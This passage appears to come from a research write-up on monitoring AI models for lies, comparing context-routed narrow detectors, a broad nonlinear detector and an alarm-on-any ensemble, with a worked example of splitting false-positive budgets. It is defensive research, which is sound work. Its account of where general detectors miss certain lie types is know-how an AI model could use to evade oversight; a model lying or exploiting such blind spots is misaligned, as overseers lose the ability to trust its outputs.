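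Choosing between narrow detectors by context makes sense when the context is known for certain before the model replies, as with the user's tier or the author of a passage. It is a poor approach when the monitor would first have to recognize the type of lie.

A broad nonlinear detector is better for long conversations and AI agents if the developer has many thousands of varied examples. With little data, it may be no better than a simpler probe.

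A set of narrow detectors that raises an alarm when any one of them fires is worth using when there are a few known types of lie, good examples of each, and evidence that a general detector misses them. The set can include the general detector, and the allowed false positives can be divided unequally. Suppose a general detector catches 80% of most lies at a false-positive rate of 1%, but practically none of two particular types. If scores follow a bell curve, tightening it to 0.8% lowers the 80% to about 78% and leaves 0.1% for each of two narrow detectors. A narrow detector that would catch 80% of its type at 1% still catches about 53% at 0.1%. Detection therefore falls by about two percentage points on most lies and rises by about fifty on each of the two types that the general detector missed.
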